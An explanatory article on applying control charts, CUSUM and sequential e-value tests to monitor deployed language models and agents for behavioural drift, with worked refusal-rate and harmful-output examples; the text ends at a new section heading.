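# Statistical process control and hypothesis testing for monitoring the outputs of AI systems

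## What is being monitored, and what an alarm means

Statistical process control is a set of methods for tracking a measurement of a process over time and deciding when it varies more than chance would explain. Hypothesis testing, the wider theory behind such decisions, provides rules for deciding from noisy data whether something has happened, with a known risk of error. Statisticians developed both in the twentieth century, first for factories and weapons tests and later for clinical trials. Researchers and companies now apply them to language models, programs that produce text one fragment (a token) at a time. They also apply them to agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a search engine or a payment system to carry out tasks in several steps.

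### From a score to an alarm

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers 5,000 customer requests a day. The staff can't read every answer, so the shop logs a few numbers for each one: whether the agent refused the request, how long the answer was, how many seconds it took, and whether the customer wrote again the next day about the same thing.

The operator first chooses a monitored score, which is a number computed from each answer or from a batch of answers. Text has no measurement as obvious as the diameter of a machine part, and a monitor can detect only changes that affect its score. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), which describes a monitoring scheme for medical uses, lists several possible scores. They include the share of factual errors that human experts find in a sample of outputs and the grade from a language-model judge, a second language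 model prompted to grade the first one's work. The scheme also includes tokens, cost and response time per query, which are easy to log and may shift when the model's behaviour does.

Suppose the shop picks the refusal rate. It needs a baseline, the period or data set that defines normal behaviour of the score. Over four weeks in which staff noticed no problems, the agent refused 2% of requests, or about 100 a day. Statisticians call the process "in control" as long as the daily count keeps varying as it did in those weeks. A process can be in control and still perform badly. If an agent misinformed a tenth of its customers throughout the baseline, it would still be in control if it kept misinforming a tenth of them.

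The control limit is the value beyond which the operator raises an alarm. If refusals occur independently, the daily count has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about ten. Operators commonly set the limits three standard deviations either side of the centre, here at 70 and 130. A day with 160 refusals therefore sets off an alarm, and somebody has to investigate. The vendor may have updated the model, a colleague may have edited the agent's standing instructions, or the connection to the order database may have failed. A product recall may also have brought in hundreds of requests that the agent ought to refuse. The alarm is the same in all these cases, because it is evidence only that the daily count no longer varies as it did in the baseline.

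### Has the stream changed, or is this output bad?

The statistician Yao Xie argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) that deployment shifts the question from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" The answer to either question can be worrying while the other is reassuring, and the shop's agent can illustrate both cases.

In the first example, the shop's policy lets the agent offer a ten per cent goodwill voucher to a customer with a complaint. During the baseline, the agent offered vouchers in 3% of conversations. One Monday it offers them in 9%, which is 450 vouchers instead of 150. A reviewer would find each of those answers polite and within policy, but the stream of outputs has changed, at some expense to the shop.

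Now suppose the agent gives one customer another customer's home address, which is about as bad as a customer-service answer can be. Refusals, answer length and response time don't change. Even if a judge gives that answer zero on a scale from 0 to 1, the day's average grade falls by at most 0.0002, so no chart of daily averages will show the error.

Factory statisticians knew a version of the voucher case. Open Oregon's *Introduction to Control Charts*, following the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, describes a chart with 30 points, all inside the limits, of which the first 25 lie above the centre line and the last five below it. The sequence is alarming even though no single point is, because a steady process would scatter its points on both sides of the line throughout.

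Operators use different tools for the second question. A guardrail classifier is a model trained or prompted to label an individual input or output as acceptable or not. An operator can place one between the agent and the customer to block what it rejects. A verifier scores the steps or the result of another model's work. In the shop, it might check a refund calculation against the order. An outlier score measures how much a single output differs from the baseline, not how bad it is, so a correct answer in Icelandic may score much higher than a routine falsehood.

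These tools can also supply the numbers for a chart. For example, an operator can average a judge's grades for single answers by day and monitor that average as a score for the whole stream. An update to the judge can then move the chart even when the agent has not changed.

### False alarms, missed detections and delay

A language model rarely gives the same answer twice because it picks each token at random from a set of weighted candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) argues for formal tests because, without them, it is hard to tell a meaningful change from this ordinary variability. A test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement that nothing of interest has happened. For the refusal chart, the null hypothesis is that the agent still refuses 2% of requests and that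 today's count differs from 100 only by chance.

A false alarm is an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, and a missed detection is no alarm when it is false. The false alarm rate is the probability of a false alarm, and it means little without its unit, such as per plotted point or per output. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025), a study of a factory process, gives the standard rate for limits at three standard deviations as about 0.0027 per plotted point, provided the points are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. With one point a day, the shop can expect a false alarm roughly once a year, or every two months if it charts six unrelated scores. A filter with the same rate per output, applied to all 5,000 answers, would wrongly flag 13 or 14 of them every day.

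Power is the probability of an alarm when something is wrong, and it increases with the size of the change. If the refusal rate jumps to 4%, the daily count doubles to around 200 and the chart will almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day. If the rate rises only to 2.4%, the expected count is 120, which is below the limit of 130, and the count would exceed the limit by chance on only about one day in six. The operator would then wait about six days on average for an alarm. This wait is called the detection delay, and it can be measured in days or in observations.

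Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a 2021 survey by Liyan Xie, Zou and colleagues, illustrates this with a simulated series of random numbers whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation. The shift is not visible in a plot of the data. A running total of the evidence for a change crossed a threshold of 2 after 60 further observations. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it would also have produced a false alarm at observation 112. The delay would differ in another run. A delay of 60 observations would last about 17 minutes for the shop's agent, but two months for an operator who gets one score a day.

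### Where the methods come from

According to NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, Walter Shewhart of the Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern control chart in a memorandum of May 16, 1924. He set out the method in his 1931 book, *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*. His chart compares the latest measurement, or the latest small batch, with fixed limits. Because it does not use earlier points, it can miss a small but lasting shift for a long time.

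The second line of work began during the Second World War at the Statistical Research Group, a Columbia University team working for the US government. The economist Milton Friedman was a member, and QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reproduces his account of the question that prompted the work. The Navy wanted to use a series of paired trials to find out which of two projectile designs was better. Standard practice was to fix the number of trials in advance. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presented a method for assessing the evidence after every trial and stopping as soon as it was strong enough to decide either way.

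In 1954, E. S. Page at Cambridge adapted Wald's test to continuous inspection. His cumulative sum chart adds up evidence for a change and resets to zero whenever the total would become negative. Unlike Wald's test, which can end by concluding that nothing is wrong, the chart continues until there is an alarm. Page also introduced a measure for such schemes, the average run length, which is the expected number of observations until an alarm. If nothing has changed, that alarm is a false one.

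### Xie's formulation for language models

Yao Xie's article applies these methods to language models. It starts by defining one observation as a completed interaction, written as the triple $X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t)$. In the shop, the prompt $P_t$ is the customer's message plus whatever the software adds to it, such as the order record and the conversation so far. The response $R_t$ is the agent's answer. The feedback $U_t$ is what follows, such as a reply from the customer, a thumbs-down, or an error from the refund system.

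Xie treats the response as a random draw whose probabilities depend on the prompt and the whole history before it. Those probabilities also depend on the model, the rule for picking tokens, the system that retrieves documents, and the conditions of deployment. An agent's behaviour can therefore change even when its vendor has not changed the model.

From each interaction and the history before it, the operator computes a score $S_t$. This reduces a tangle of text and tool calls to a single sequence of numbers, on which the older methods can work. The alarm time is

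$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(S_1, \dots, S_t) > b\},$$

that is, the first moment at which a detection statistic $W_t$, calculated from all the scores so far, exceeds a threshold $b$. The operator chooses $b$ to keep false alarms rare while the system behaves as in the baseline.

$\tau$ is a stopping time, meaning that whether the alarm sounds at step $t$ depends only on what the operator has recorded by step $t$. The first day with more than 130 refusals is a stopping time, but the day with the most refusals this year is not, because nobody can identify it until the year ends.

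Xie would build the score from the observable record of prompts, answers and feedback. Measurements from inside the model can help where they exist, but they are specific to one model, and a company that rents its model from a vendor may not have access to them. After an alarm, the operator might recalibrate the system, switch to a fallback, order an audit, bring in human reviewers or suspend a feature. The article is a position piece for a discussion in *The American Statistician*. It reports no experiments and gives no worked procedure for setting $b$ when scores depend on one another, as Xie says they normally do in a deployed model.

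### Why the answers are not independent

Two observations are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The limits of 70 and 130 relied on independence, and the shop's data violate it in several ways. Within a conversation, the agent's earlier answers are part of the next prompt, so one mistaken refusal makes another more likely. A late delivery van can lead a hundred customers to write about the same problem in the same hour. Customers also adapt, and a phrase that wins a refund tends to spread among them.

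Industrial statisticians met this problem when it became easy to take frequent measurements. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) notes that sensors can now sample a process almost as often as one likes, which makes dependence between successive readings inevitable. Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart*, list other causes of dependence, including queues, where each customer's waiting time depends on those of earlier customers. The queue example is close to the shop's situation.

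This kind of dependence makes totals and averages vary more than the textbook formula allows. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues' formula for the variance of an average (the square of its standard deviation) adds a term for every pair of correlated observations in the sample. If the correlation is one half between neighbouring answers, one quarter between answers two places apart, and so on, the variance triples in a large sample. The standard deviation of the shop's daily count then rises from ten to 17, its limits lie only 1.7 standard deviations from the centre, and a false alarm comes about one day in twelve instead of once a year. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* judged classical charts inadequate for a factory with this problem, because they would have stopped its process far more often than the existing rules did.

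One remedy is to model the dependence and chart the residuals, the part of each measurement that the model fails to predict. Another is to chart the original measurements and widen the limits to account for the dependence. Widening the limits consistently did better in the numerical comparisons of Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues, though they assumed that the form and strength of the dependence were known. Residuals are also harder to interpret than the original measurements. The shop could more simply set its limits from the spread of the daily totals in the baseline. That accounts for dependence within a day, but not for slow movement over weeks.

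The behaviour of agents that keep a memory and learn can be expected to change slowly. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a small group of agents that exchanged information about a changing environment, and charted a score of the group's behaviour against a baseline from early in the run. The score drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only keeping up with new facts. Their behaviour had changed since the baseline, so the null hypothesis was false and the alarms were correct in that sense, but an operator investigating them would have found no fault to repair.

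## Mathematical results: control charts and how fast they react

Shewhart divided the causes of variation into two kinds. Common causes are part of how a process normally works, and removing them requires changing the process itself. Special causes are unusual disruptions that people can trace and remove. The textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* illustrates the difference with an eleven-year-old boy who recorded how many minutes after eight his school bus came each morning. Traffic, weather and passengers at earlier stops made the time vary around an average of 19 minutes. Two arrivals were above the upper control limit of 27.4 minutes. The boy had noted a cause for each, a broken door opener on one day and a new driver on the other.

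A language model's refusal rate varies through common causes, such as the random choice of tokens and the daily mix of questions, and special causes, such as an edit to the system prompt. A control chart is a rule for deciding when to look for a special cause.

### Setting the limits and then using them

With $\mu_0$ for the baseline average of the monitored score and $\sigma_0$ for its standard deviation, Shewhart's control limits are $\mu_0 \pm 3\sigma_0$. For refusals, the standard deviation follows from the rate itself. If each of $n$ answers is a refusal with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of refusals has a binomial distribution with mean $np$ and variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing by $n$ gives the limits for the daily proportion:

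$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Statisticians use control charts in two phases. In Phase I the operator collects past data, usually at least 25 samples, computes provisional limits and investigates every point outside them. If the operator finds the cause of a point and can prevent it from recurring, they remove that point and recalculate the limits. In Phase II the limits stay fixed, and the operator compares each new point with them.

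The same chapter describes a plant that made cardboard cans for orange juice. Its staff inspected 30 samples of 50 cans and found two samples with too many defects. They traced one to an inexperienced temporary worker and the other to a new batch of cardboard, addressed both causes, and recalculated the limits without those samples. The remaining samples still averaged 21.5% defective cans. The average fell to about 11% only after engineers adjusted the machine, and the plant then needed new limits.

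An operator of a language model would likewise delete a day on which the document search failed, for example. But deleting a day merely because it looks odd makes the limits too narrow and causes false alarms later.

### A refusal rate that rises from 5% to 6%

Xie proposes monitoring refusal behaviour, among other properties. Suppose a bank's reviewers read a random sample of 400 of its assistant's answers every day and count the refusals. The baseline rate is 5%, or 20 refusals a day. The variance is 400 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 19, so the standard deviation is 4.36 refusals and the limits are 6.9 and 33.1 refusals, or 1.7% and 8.3%. The upper alarm therefore goes off at 34 or more refusals in a day.

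If an update raises the true rate to 6%, the bank gets four more refusals a day on average, less than one standard deviation. The upper limit is 1.91 standard deviations above the new average, and the count exceeds it with probability 0.028 under the normal approximation. If the probability of an alarm is the same every day and the days are independent, the average wait for an alarm is one divided by that probability, or 36 days. The exact binomial probability is 0.0273, which gives an average wait of 37 days.

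The normal approximation is much less accurate for false alarms. When nothing has changed, it gives a daily probability of 0.00135 of crossing the upper limit, or one false alarm every 741 days on average. The exact probability is 0.00207, or one every 483 days, because binomial counts with a low rate have a longer tail above the average than below it.

Individual waits vary widely around these averages. The bank has a 6% chance of a false alarm within the first 30 days. After the rise to 6%, one wait in ten would last longer than 83 days.

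The skew also makes the chart slower to detect a fall in the refusal rate than a rise. If the rate fell from 5% to 4%, the count would cross the lower limit only when it dropped to six or fewer, which would take 286 days on average by the exact binomial calculation. A fall may be more serious than a rise, since it can mean that the assistant has begun to answer requests it should decline.

Auditing 1,600 answers a day would cut the average delay in detecting the rise to 6% to about seven days, but it would take four times as much of the reviewers' time. Some operators instead add rules about patterns, such as an alarm after seven consecutive points on the same side of the centre line. Such rules add many false alarms. In a steady process with symmetrical variation, the seven-point rule alone gives a false alarm every 127 points on average.

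### Charts that use earlier days

Two other charts use the earlier points that Shewhart's limits ignore. The first is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. Each day the operator updates a running average $z_t$ with the new observation $x_t$:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}, \qquad z_0 = \mu_0.$$

The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights on older counts shrink. With $\lambda = 0.2$, today's count has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16%, and the count from ten days ago about 2%. With $\lambda = 1$, the chart is a Shewhart chart.

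Averaging shrinks the spread. In the long run the variance of $z_t$ must satisfy $v = \lambda^2\sigma_0^2 + (1-\lambda)^2 v$, which gives $v = \sigma_0^2\lambda/(2-\lambda)$. The limits are therefore

$$\mu_0 \pm L\sigma_0\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}},$$

and slightly narrower during the first few days, when the average has had less time to vary. The multiplier $L$ sets the false alarm rate. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $L = 2.938$, the bank's upper limit is 24.3 refusals instead of 33.1. A rise to 6% brings the long-run average to 24, so a small chance fluctuation is enough for an alarm.

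The second is Page's cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Its version for increases is

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \frac{x_t - \mu_0}{\sigma_0} - k\right), \qquad C_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ is the excess over the baseline that the operator tolerates each day without adding to the total, and the usual choice is half the shift that the operator wants to detect. A larger $h$ makes false alarms rarer and detection slower.

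For the bank, we use $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, both in standard deviations. Each day, we add the number of refusals minus 22.2 to a running total, which is set to zero if it would fall below zero. The alarm sounds when the total passes 21.8. At the baseline rate, the total falls by 2.2 a day on average, so it stays near zero most of the time. At a 6% refusal rate, it rises by 1.8 a day on average and reaches the limit in about 12 days.

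| Upward chart for the bank | False alarm, normal approximation | False alarm, binomial counts | Delay at 6%, normal approximation | Delay at 6%, binomial counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | every 741 days | every 483 days | 36 days | 37 days |
| CUSUM | every 931 days | every 700 days or so | 12 days | about 12 days |

For counts, the Shewhart figures are exact and the CUSUM figures come from an approximation that allows for the skew. The CUSUM raises false alarms less often than the Shewhart chart and has a third of the delay.

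A second total, for decreases, would also detect a fall to 4% in about 12 days, compared with 286 days on the Shewhart chart, but it would add false alarms. Under the normal approximation, two CUSUMs that each average 931 days between false alarms would together average one every 465 days. This figure comes from the kind of relation that JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) uses to combine the two sides.

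The bank's change is small, which favours charts with a memory. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from the same textbook, gives average run lengths over a range of shifts, for independent and normally distributed observations and charts that look in both directions:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM ($k=0.5$, $h=5$) | EWMA ($\lambda=0.2$) | EWMA ($\lambda=0.4$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
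| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

CUSUM and EWMA with $\lambda = 0.2$ perform almost identically here. The Shewhart chart reacts as fast as they do only for shifts of three standard deviations or more. If the bank's refusal rate doubled to 10% overnight, the Shewhart chart would raise an alarm on the first day about six times in seven, while a CUSUM starting from zero would do so only a little more than one time in four. Many operators therefore run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM side by side.

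Starting the CUSUM at $h/2$ instead of zero makes it more sensitive just after a repair, in case the repair has failed. For a shift of one standard deviation, the average delay falls from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. For a language model, the natural time to use this head start is just after a rollback to an earlier version.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

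The tables show that CUSUM detects small shifts faster than a Shewhart chart, but they don't show whether another rule could be faster than CUSUM. Gary Lorden partly answered that question in 1971. He assumed that the observations are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it, and that the time of the change is unknown.

Under those assumptions the natural CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios:

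$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right),$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ give the probability of an observation before and after the change. For the bank, a refusal is 1.2 times as likely at 6% as at 5%, so each one adds $\log 1.2 = 0.182$ to the total. Every other answer subtracts 0.0106. A day's answers cancel out at 21.9 refusals, very near the 22.2 that the ordinary allowance of 0.5 implied. The bank's simple chart is thus almost the theoretical one for a rise from 5% to 6%.

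Among rules that average at least $\gamma$ observations before a false alarm, Lorden looked for the one with the smallest worst-case delay. As *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, his worst case covers every time at which the change might come and everything that might have happened before it. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the total at zero when the change arrives. Lorden proved that CUSUM becomes optimal in this sense as $\gamma$ grows without limit. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal, a result that holds for every $\gamma \ge 1$ according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025).

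The theorem depends on the criterion as well as the assumptions. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) calls Lorden's double worst case overly pessimistic. In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed keeping the worst case over change times but averaging over what happened before the change. The 2011 survey listed his version of the problem as still unsolved. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recommends measuring delay from a change at any point, rather than from a change at the start of monitoring. The bank's figure of 12 days assumes that the change happens at the start. A CUSUM that has been running for months may already be above zero when the rate rises, and the delay is then somewhat shorter.

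Lorden's theory also yields a formula for the best possible delay when false alarms are very rare:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}.$$

Here $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence per observation after the change. For a rise from 5% to 6% it is 0.397 per day. With $\gamma = 700$ the formula gives 16.5 days, more than the 12 that the CUSUM needs, because it leaves out terms that matter until $\gamma$ is very large. The formula is therefore not a hard lower bound at moderate $\gamma$. It is more reliable for predicting how much the delay grows as false alarms become rarer. Making them ten times rarer adds about $\ln 10 / 0.397$, or six days, to the bank's delay.

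*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies CUSUM to the tokens within a single answer and extends the formula to scores that are not log-likelihood ratios. If a score carries less information than $D$, the delay grows in proportion. Suppose the bank replaces its reviewers with a judge model that misses a fifth of the refusals and wrongly marks 2% of the other answers as refusals. When the true refusal rate rises from 5% to 6%, the recorded rate rises from 5.9% to 6.7%. The evidence per day falls by almost half, and a CUSUM with the same settings takes about 22 days to signal instead of 12.

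An operator seldom knows the distribution after the change. The bank can design its chart for 6%, but if the rate rises only to 5.3%, the average count of 21.2 is below the 22.2 that the chart subtracts each day, so an alarm still requires a run of counts that are high by chance. In theory, the assumption of independence is easier to relax. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that CUSUM remains optimal in the limit for dependent observations under certain regularity conditions. But the operator must then compute each likelihood ratio given all earlier observations, which requires a model of how the answers depend on one another before and after the change, and nobody has such a model for a deployed assistant.

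### A baseline that is too short

The run lengths so far are for a bank that knows its baseline rate exactly. If the bank instead sets the limits from ten days of audits, or 4,000 answers, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.34 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be off by that much.

If the estimate is one standard error too low, at 4.66%, the Shewhart alarm is set at 32 refusals instead of 34. False alarms then occur every 150 days instead of every 483, and the delay in detecting a true rise to 6% falls to 16 days. If the estimate is one standard error too high, the alarm is set at 35 refusals, false alarms occur every 906 days, and the delay is 58 days. The bank can't tell which of these false alarm rates and delays apply to its own chart.

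The error affects the CUSUM more, because it goes into the total every day. Any chart that is sensitive to small changes is also sensitive to small errors in the baseline. With the low estimate, an unchanged process looks as if it had shifted up by a third of a standard deviation, and the average time to a false alarm falls from 931 days to about 80 by the normal approximation.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends a correction by the statisticians Gandy and Kvaloy. The method simulates many alternative baselines from the real one and finds how wide the limits must be for each to give the promised run length. The operator then adopts a width that suffices for 90% of them. In an example with 100 baseline observations, the multiplier $L$ of an EWMA chart rose from 2.938 to 3.384. The chapter says the wider limits delay detection only slightly, a finding it attributes to Gandy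 and Kvaloy. It illustrates this with one simulated series, in which the chart detected a shift of one standard deviation at the ninth observation, but a single series is weak support.

Collecting a longer baseline is the obvious alternative, but it assumes that the assistant and its customers don't change during collection. Updating the baseline continually can make the monitor adapt to a slow deterioration, a problem discussed in the later section on what such monitors cannot guarantee.

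### Outputs that vary together

Correlation between answers, which widened the spread of the shop's daily totals, also affects the bank. Random sampling reduces it, since two audited answers seldom come from the same conversation. But questions differ between Mondays and Saturdays, and sampling within each day doesn't remove the correlation this causes.

If the true refusal rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the variance of the daily count rises from 19 to 35. The upper limit is then 2.2 standard deviations above the average, and the normal approximation gives a false alarm every 74 days on average instead of every 741. For the CUSUM, the average time between false alarms drops from 931 days to about 115. If the bank, like the shop, sets its limits from the observed spread of the daily counts, it restores its false alarm rate, but the Shewhart chart's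 average delay in detecting the rise to 6% roughly doubles, from 36 days to 74.

Even limits based on the observed spread can be too narrow. A common method, used for the bus chart, estimates the spread from the differences between successive observations, so that a few unusual days don't inflate the limits. When neighbouring days resemble each other, these differences are small and the method underestimates the spread. If the correlation between consecutive days is one half, the limits lie 2.1 standard deviations from the centre instead of 3, and about 3.4% of ordinary days fall outside them instead of 0.27%.

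Correlation between days causes particular trouble for charts that combine data from past days. A week of unusual questions adds to the CUSUM's total each day, just as a lasting change in the model would.

### Rare events

The worst outputs are usually rare, and limits set at three standard deviations are badly wrong for rare events. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses data from a Motorola factory that tested wires by pulling them until they broke. Breaks of one worrying type averaged 1.88 per sample of 16 wires. The upper limit was 5.99 and the lower limit was zero, so no count could signal an improvement. The calculated time to a false alarm was 79 samples, compared with 741 for a normal distribution with only an upper limit.

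A CUSUM on the raw counts did better. With an allowance of 2 breaks and a limit of 10, its calculated time to a false alarm was 109 samples, and its calculated delay in detecting a rise to 3.2 breaks was 8.8 samples, compared with 9.5 for the Shewhart chart. On the factory's data, the CUSUM raised an alarm at sample 10 and the Shewhart chart at sample 14. The improvement in calculated delay is small because an average of two events per sample gives any chart little information.

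Operators should compute limits for rare events from the binomial distribution or its Poisson approximation rather than the normal distribution. If a harmful output occurs once in 100,000 answers, auditing 400 answers a day would find one case about every eight months, so a chart of daily counts is useless at that volume.

### Many charts at once

A company will probably use more than one chart. It may track refusals, answer length, cost and a judge's grade for each of five products, which makes 20 charts. If each chart raises a false alarm every 370 days on average and the charts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is $1 - (1 - 0.0027)^{20} = 0.053$, or about one every 19 days. With 100 charts, the company would get one about every four days, and staff who investigate that often without finding a problem will soon stop investigating.

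Wider limits solve the problem but slow detection, and the added delay depends on the chart. To get back to one false alarm every 370 days across all 20 charts, each Shewhart chart needs limits at 3.82 standard deviations instead of three. The bank's refusal chart would then raise its upper alarm at 37 refusals, and by the exact binomial calculation a rise to 6% would take 154 days to detect instead of 37. Raising a CUSUM's limit from 5 to about 8 makes its false alarms 20 times rarer and lengthens its delay from 12 days to 19. The CUSUM slows less because its delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, as Lorden's formula shows. This is the strongest practical argument for using CUSUM to detect small, lasting changes when an operator has many scores to monitor.

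Charts computed from the same 400 answers are not independent. A failed document search may raise refusals, shorten answers and lower the judge's grades on the same day, and chance fluctuations can also move several charts at once. False alarms therefore cluster on fewer days, and several simultaneous alarms are weaker evidence of a real change than they would be if the charts were independent.

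## Mathematical results: tests that can be checked after every output

Operators read a control chart every day and accept an occasional false alarm. A textbook hypothesis test is designed to be read once, after a number of observations fixed in advance. It produces a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true, and the usual rule is to reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The resulting false alarm rate of 5% applies only to that one reading, so it does not cover an operator who tests a deployed model every day.

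### What repeated looks do to an ordinary test

Suppose the bank runs a separate 5% test on each day's audited answers. If nothing has changed and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 14 days is $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or 51%. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a software library for monitoring AI systems, points out that a false alarm becomes almost certain if the tests go on long enough.

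The bank could instead pool all its answers since launch and repeat the test as the pool grows. Successive tests then share most of their data, so their false alarms tend to coincide, and the chance of at least one grows more slowly. With five equally spaced tests on normally distributed data, that chance is about 14%, compared with 23% for five independent tests. It reaches about 25% after 20 tests and also approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

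Researchers in other fields also decide whether to collect more data after checking if their results are significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces statisticians' complaints about this practice to the 1940s and quotes a 1954 phrase for it, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The paper also cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted doing this.

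A simple fix is to divide the 5% among the planned looks, for example 0.36% for each of 14 daily looks. But this requires the bank to know in advance how many looks it will take, and the monitoring has no planned end date.

### Wald's likelihood ratio

Suppose a bank's policy allows at most 1% of its assistant's answers to be harmful, and reviewers label randomly chosen answers one at a time. The null hypothesis is that the rate of harmful answers is at most 1%. The bank is worried about a rate of 3%.

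Wald's test compares how probable the labels are under the two rates. A harmful answer is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%. A harmless answer is 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, times as likely. After $n$ answers of which $k$ are harmful, the likelihood ratio is

$$M_n = 3^k \left(\frac{0.97}{0.99}\right)^{n-k}.$$

For a false alarm probability $\alpha$ and a missed detection probability $\beta$, Wald's test accepts the higher rate when this ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and the lower rate when it falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. These limits are approximate because the ratio usually jumps past them instead of landing on them. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the limits are 16 and 0.21.

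The lower limit suited the Navy, which wanted to finish its trials and choose a projectile. For the bank, it would end monitoring after 77 harmless answers in a row, even though the assistant might get worse later. Without the lower limit, the test can never end with the conclusion that all is well, so $\beta$ is no longer needed and the upper limit becomes $1/\alpha = 20$.

### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

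A limit of 20 can keep false alarms at 5% even if monitoring never ends. One can show this by treating the likelihood ratio as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and stakes it on the claim that the harmful rate exceeds 1%. Each harmful answer triples this wealth, and each harmless one reduces it by about 2%.

At a rate of exactly 1%, the average factor is

$$0.01 \times 3 + 0.99 \times \frac{0.97}{0.99} = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1.$$

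The game is therefore fair. If the true rate is below 1%, the average factor is below 1 and the gambler loses money on average, so the same bet works for the whole null hypothesis of "at most 1%". Ramdas and Wang (2024) show in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that this holds for a wide class of one-sided hypotheses if the bet is the likelihood ratio against the boundary value.

An e-value is a non-negative number, such as the factor for one answer, whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. An e-process is a running version that is updated after each output. Its average must still be at most 1 at every stopping time, which is a moment chosen without knowledge of future outputs.

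The result that protects the bank is Ville's inequality, published in 1939. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $b$ is at most $1/b$. The proof is short:

1. Let the gambler stop betting as soon as wealth reaches $b$, and keep the money from then on.
2. No bet had a positive expected gain, and stopping doesn't create one. After any number $N$ of answers, the average wealth is therefore still at most 1.
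3. Let $q$ be the probability that wealth has reached $b$ by then. The gambler holds at least $b$ in those cases and at least zero in all others, so the average wealth is at least $bq$.
4. It follows that $bq \le 1$, or $q \le 1/b$. This is true for every $N$, however large, so it is true of the whole future.

With $b = 20$, the probability of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime is at most 5%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies the inequality to validating deployed classifiers and stresses that the bound holds regardless of when or why monitoring stops. The bank may check the monitor after every answer, stop when its budget runs out, or continue because the evidence looks interesting.

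### A short run by hand

Suppose the harmful answers among the first 71 are numbers 20, 45, 60 and 71.

| Answers | Labels | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | harmless | 0.68 |
| 20 | harmful | 2.04 |
| 21–44 | harmless | 1.25 |
| 45 | harmful | 3.74 |
| 46–59 | harmless | 2.81 |
| 60 | harmful | 8.44 |
| 61–70 | harmless | 6.88 |
| 71 | harmful | 20.6, alarm |

If the fourth harmful answer had been number 73, the wealth would have reached only 19.8. The rule is equivalent to a list of deadlines. The alarm sounds if the third harmful answer comes by answer 17, the fourth by 72, the fifth by 127, or the sixth by 182. Each further harmful answer extends the deadline by about 55 answers.

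Because wealth multiplies, its logarithm adds up, and the average change in the logarithm determines how quickly the alarm comes. At a true rate of 3% it is

$$0.03 \ln 3 + 0.97 \ln \frac{0.97}{0.99} = 0.0132 \text{ per answer.}$$

The alarm sounds when the logarithm of wealth reaches $\ln 20 = 3.0$, which should take roughly 230 answers on average. The true average is about 260, because wealth normally jumps past 20 instead of landing exactly on it. Half of the alarms come within 182 answers, but more than a fifth take over 346.

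An alarm is evidence that the rate is above 1%, but not that it is 3%, because a rate of 10% would trigger the same alarm in roughly 33 answers. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) illustrates the general point with simulations in which a test designed for one kind of change accumulated evidence from another.

### What the guarantee costs

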